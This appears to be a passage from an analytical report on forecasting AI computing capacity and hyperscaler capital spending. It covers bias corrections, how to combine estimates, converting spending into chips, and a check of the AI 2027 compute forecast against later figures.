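The expected multiplier depends most on the amount of shrinkage. Without shrinkage, it would be 1.29. With no correction for past errors, the downturn scenario alone would lower it to 0.96. The chance of a downturn matters second most, and a 37% chance would cancel the upward correction. Refining the past ratios hardly changes the multiplier, so it isn't worth much of a forecaster's time.

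Adding a past bust to the three boom years is a mistake, because halving the average log ratio already accounts for that risk. A bust with a ratio of 0.7 would lower the average from 0.33 to 0.16, which is about what halving does. A forecaster who added the bust, halved the result and then added a downturn scenario would be counting the same risk three times.

### Adding other evidence

Combining a bank's estimate with one from a different kind of evidence can be more accurate than using either alone. If their errors are independent, the best weight for each is proportional to 1 ÷ error². Suppose a corrected bank forecast implies 12 million H100-equivalents with an error of 30%, and the electricity available to data centres implies 9 million with an error of 20%. The bank forecast then gets a weight of 31% and the electricity estimate 69%. Averaging the logarithms with these weights gives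 9.8 million, with an error of 17%.

If both estimates depend on the same guess about which chips companies will install, their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined error is about 20% even with the best weights, so including the bank's figure barely improves accuracy. If two estimates differ by much more than their errors can explain, the forecaster should check for a mismatch in units before averaging them.

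Physical evidence is also incomplete. A power connection limits how many chips a site can run but doesn't show that anyone has installed them. Satellite images can support a good count for the sites they cover, but the rest of a company's chips remain a guess, as with Amazon's Trainium2. Both kinds of evidence are most useful for checking timing. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), describes a widening gap between spending money and bringing computing capacity online, because of queues for grid connections, permits, skilled labour and electrical equipment. So a corrected spending forecast can be right for 2027 even if much of the computing power doesn't arrive until 2028.

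Some estimates that look independent are built from analysts' forecasts. Lee and Greenbaum put AI capital spending at $765 billion in 2026, close to the June consensus of $755 billion for the five hyperscalers' capex. But they started from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of spending on computing equipment, and added the cost of buildings and power. Their total also includes spending by other companies and excludes spending unrelated to AI. The match is therefore weak evidence that the capex consensus is right.

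### Removing price changes

TrendForce recently raised its forecast of 2027 capex growth from 50% to 60%, which adds almost $100 billion across the nine companies it covers. *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (金融界, 2026) attributes the increase mainly to higher expected server prices, component shortages that push up quotes, and suppliers demanding payment in advance. Higher prices don't add computing power, and advance payments are for computing power that arrives later. A forecaster who converted the whole revision into 2027 chips would therefore include hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody had planned to make.

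Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions allow a rough conversion from spending to chips. They assume that each of Nvidia's Rubin chips, with its share of the server, costs $80,500 and needs 3 kilowatts of power, plus 20% for cooling and other overheads. They also assume $15 million per megawatt for the data centre and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply. At a newly built site, the total is about $144,000 per chip, so $100 billion buys about 700,000 chips. They also say that next-generation data centres increasingly cost $15 million to $20 million per megawatt. At $20 million, the total rises to about $162,000 per chip, and $100 billion buys about 620,000.

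That 11% drop is as large as the upward correction in the worked example, so the forecaster should divide the corrected spending by the price expected now, not the price the bank assumed. The past capex ratios already include price surprises, and dividing by an old price would count spending caused by higher prices as extra chips.

Physical limits on production can also rule out a correction that seems right in dollars. If TSMC has already ordered the machines it will use next year, raising a bank's chip forecast by 18% may imply more chips than TSMC can package. The extra money is then more likely to go into higher prices, buildings or later deliveries.

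### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, included a detailed projection of computing power. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) built this projection from industry figures and corrected some of them.

TSMC had announced plans to increase its advanced packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected capacity to double each year instead, because it had grown about 2.5-fold in 2024. Dean then divided by 1.2 to get 1.65-fold annual growth, because increasingly advanced packaging would be harder to make, with lower yields and changes to production lines. The forecast uses the same method for high-bandwidth memory, starting from SK Hynix's projection of 1.6-fold growth in demand.

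The first adjustment, to twofold annual growth, kept half of the log difference between the announced rate of 1.6 and the latest rate of 2.5. This is the same shrinkage as in the worked example, though Dean doesn't describe it this way. The second adjustment, to 1.65, removed nearly all of the remaining difference. Compared with the announced rate, growing 1.65-fold a year gives only 10% more capacity after three years, while doubling each year would give almost twice the capacity.

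The upward adjustment looks sound so far. Epoch AI's benchmarks imply that packaging capacity grew 1.87-fold in 2025 and will grow 1.4-fold in 2026. Mizuho's higher forecast implies that capacity will double in 2026.

The discount for difficulty is harder to defend. Dividing by 1.2 every year for three years means each unit of packaging capacity produces 42% less by the end. Packaging yields were already high or improving, so they can't account for the drop. New products can slow production temporarily, but that shouldn't reduce growth every year.

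The table compares Dean's figures for 2025 with later ones.

| Quantity | Dean, April 2025 | Later figure | Difference in what they count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power made in 2025 | 11m H100-equivalents | 7.6m in Nvidia's Blackwells up to October | Dean counts all designers; some Blackwells shipped in late 2024 |
| Cumulative total, end of 2025 | 18m H100-equivalents | At least 13m | The later figure leaves out Google, AMD and two months of Nvidia's sales |
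| Yearly growth in computing power made | 2.2-fold | About 2.5-fold | Epoch AI measures chips sold each quarter |
| Spending in 2025 | $400bn | About $412bn | Dean counts AI data centres worldwide; the later figure is all capex at five companies |

The 13 million figure adds together Nvidia's disclosed Hopper and Blackwell totals, Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2025. It omits Google's chips, the chips Nvidia designed for China, and Nvidia's pre-Hopper models. These missing products probably account for much of the remaining 5 million, since Google is one of the largest makers of AI chips.

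Dean's and Epoch AI's H100-equivalents are close enough to compare. Dean defines the unit by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. For the H100's 8-bit rate, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, the value Dean uses. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rate directly, so the two should give similar ratios for most chips. However, Dean's estimate includes any chip above a performance threshold, while Epoch AI counts the main AI products of six designers.

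Allowing for these differences, the forecast for 2025 was probably close. This is good evidence that Dean's general method works nine months ahead, but weak evidence for each adjustment, because too large a discount could have offset another error. The 2027 forecast, of 60 million H100-equivalents made that year and 100 million in total, will be a harder test.

Dean was less sceptical of companies' spending plans and accepted the 2025 budgets that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had announced, which totalled $320 billion. By August 2025, analysts already expected those companies to spend about $350 billion.

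### Whether analysts have already learned

After three years of forecasts that were too low, analysts may have raised their assumptions. If so, an upward correction would no longer be needed. Some evidence supports this worry. Campbell and colleagues found that the best machine's advantage over analysts has narrowed in recent years. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) found that analysts whose employers had invested in AI caught up with an AI system once new kinds of data became available. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* found that analysts with technical training began to overreact much more after about 2013, so a correction estimated from their earlier forecasts would have been wrong for their later ones.

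Other habits have lasted. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) repeated Guedj and Bouchaud's measure of bias on earnings forecasts by 2,810 analysts from 2012 to 2019, and found that the analysts were still optimistic despite having had decades to learn from thousands of reported results.

Analysts show little sign of learning from past errors in their capex forecasts. At the start of both 2025 and 2026, the consensus was that growth would fall by more than half. The September consensus of $1.1 trillion for 2027 implies another such fall, from an expected 87% in 2026 to about 38%. Analysts could be right this time, since growth of 87% can't continue for long.

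The halved correction already allows for the possibility that analysts have corrected their bias. If they are equally likely to have corrected it fully or to have learned nothing, the expected multiplier before any downturn is the average of 1 and 1.39, or about 1.2, which is close to the halved correction's 1.18. If the bank's $1 trillion estimate turns out to be exactly right, the final figure of $1.11 trillion will be 11% too high. If the old bias persists in full, the final figure will be 20% too low, and the uncorrected estimate 28% too low.

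The companies' next results will help show which is happening. In early 2026, one round of results and guidance raised the consensus for that year by 24%. If the equivalent round in early 2027 barely moves the consensus for 2027, the forecaster should reduce or drop the correction.
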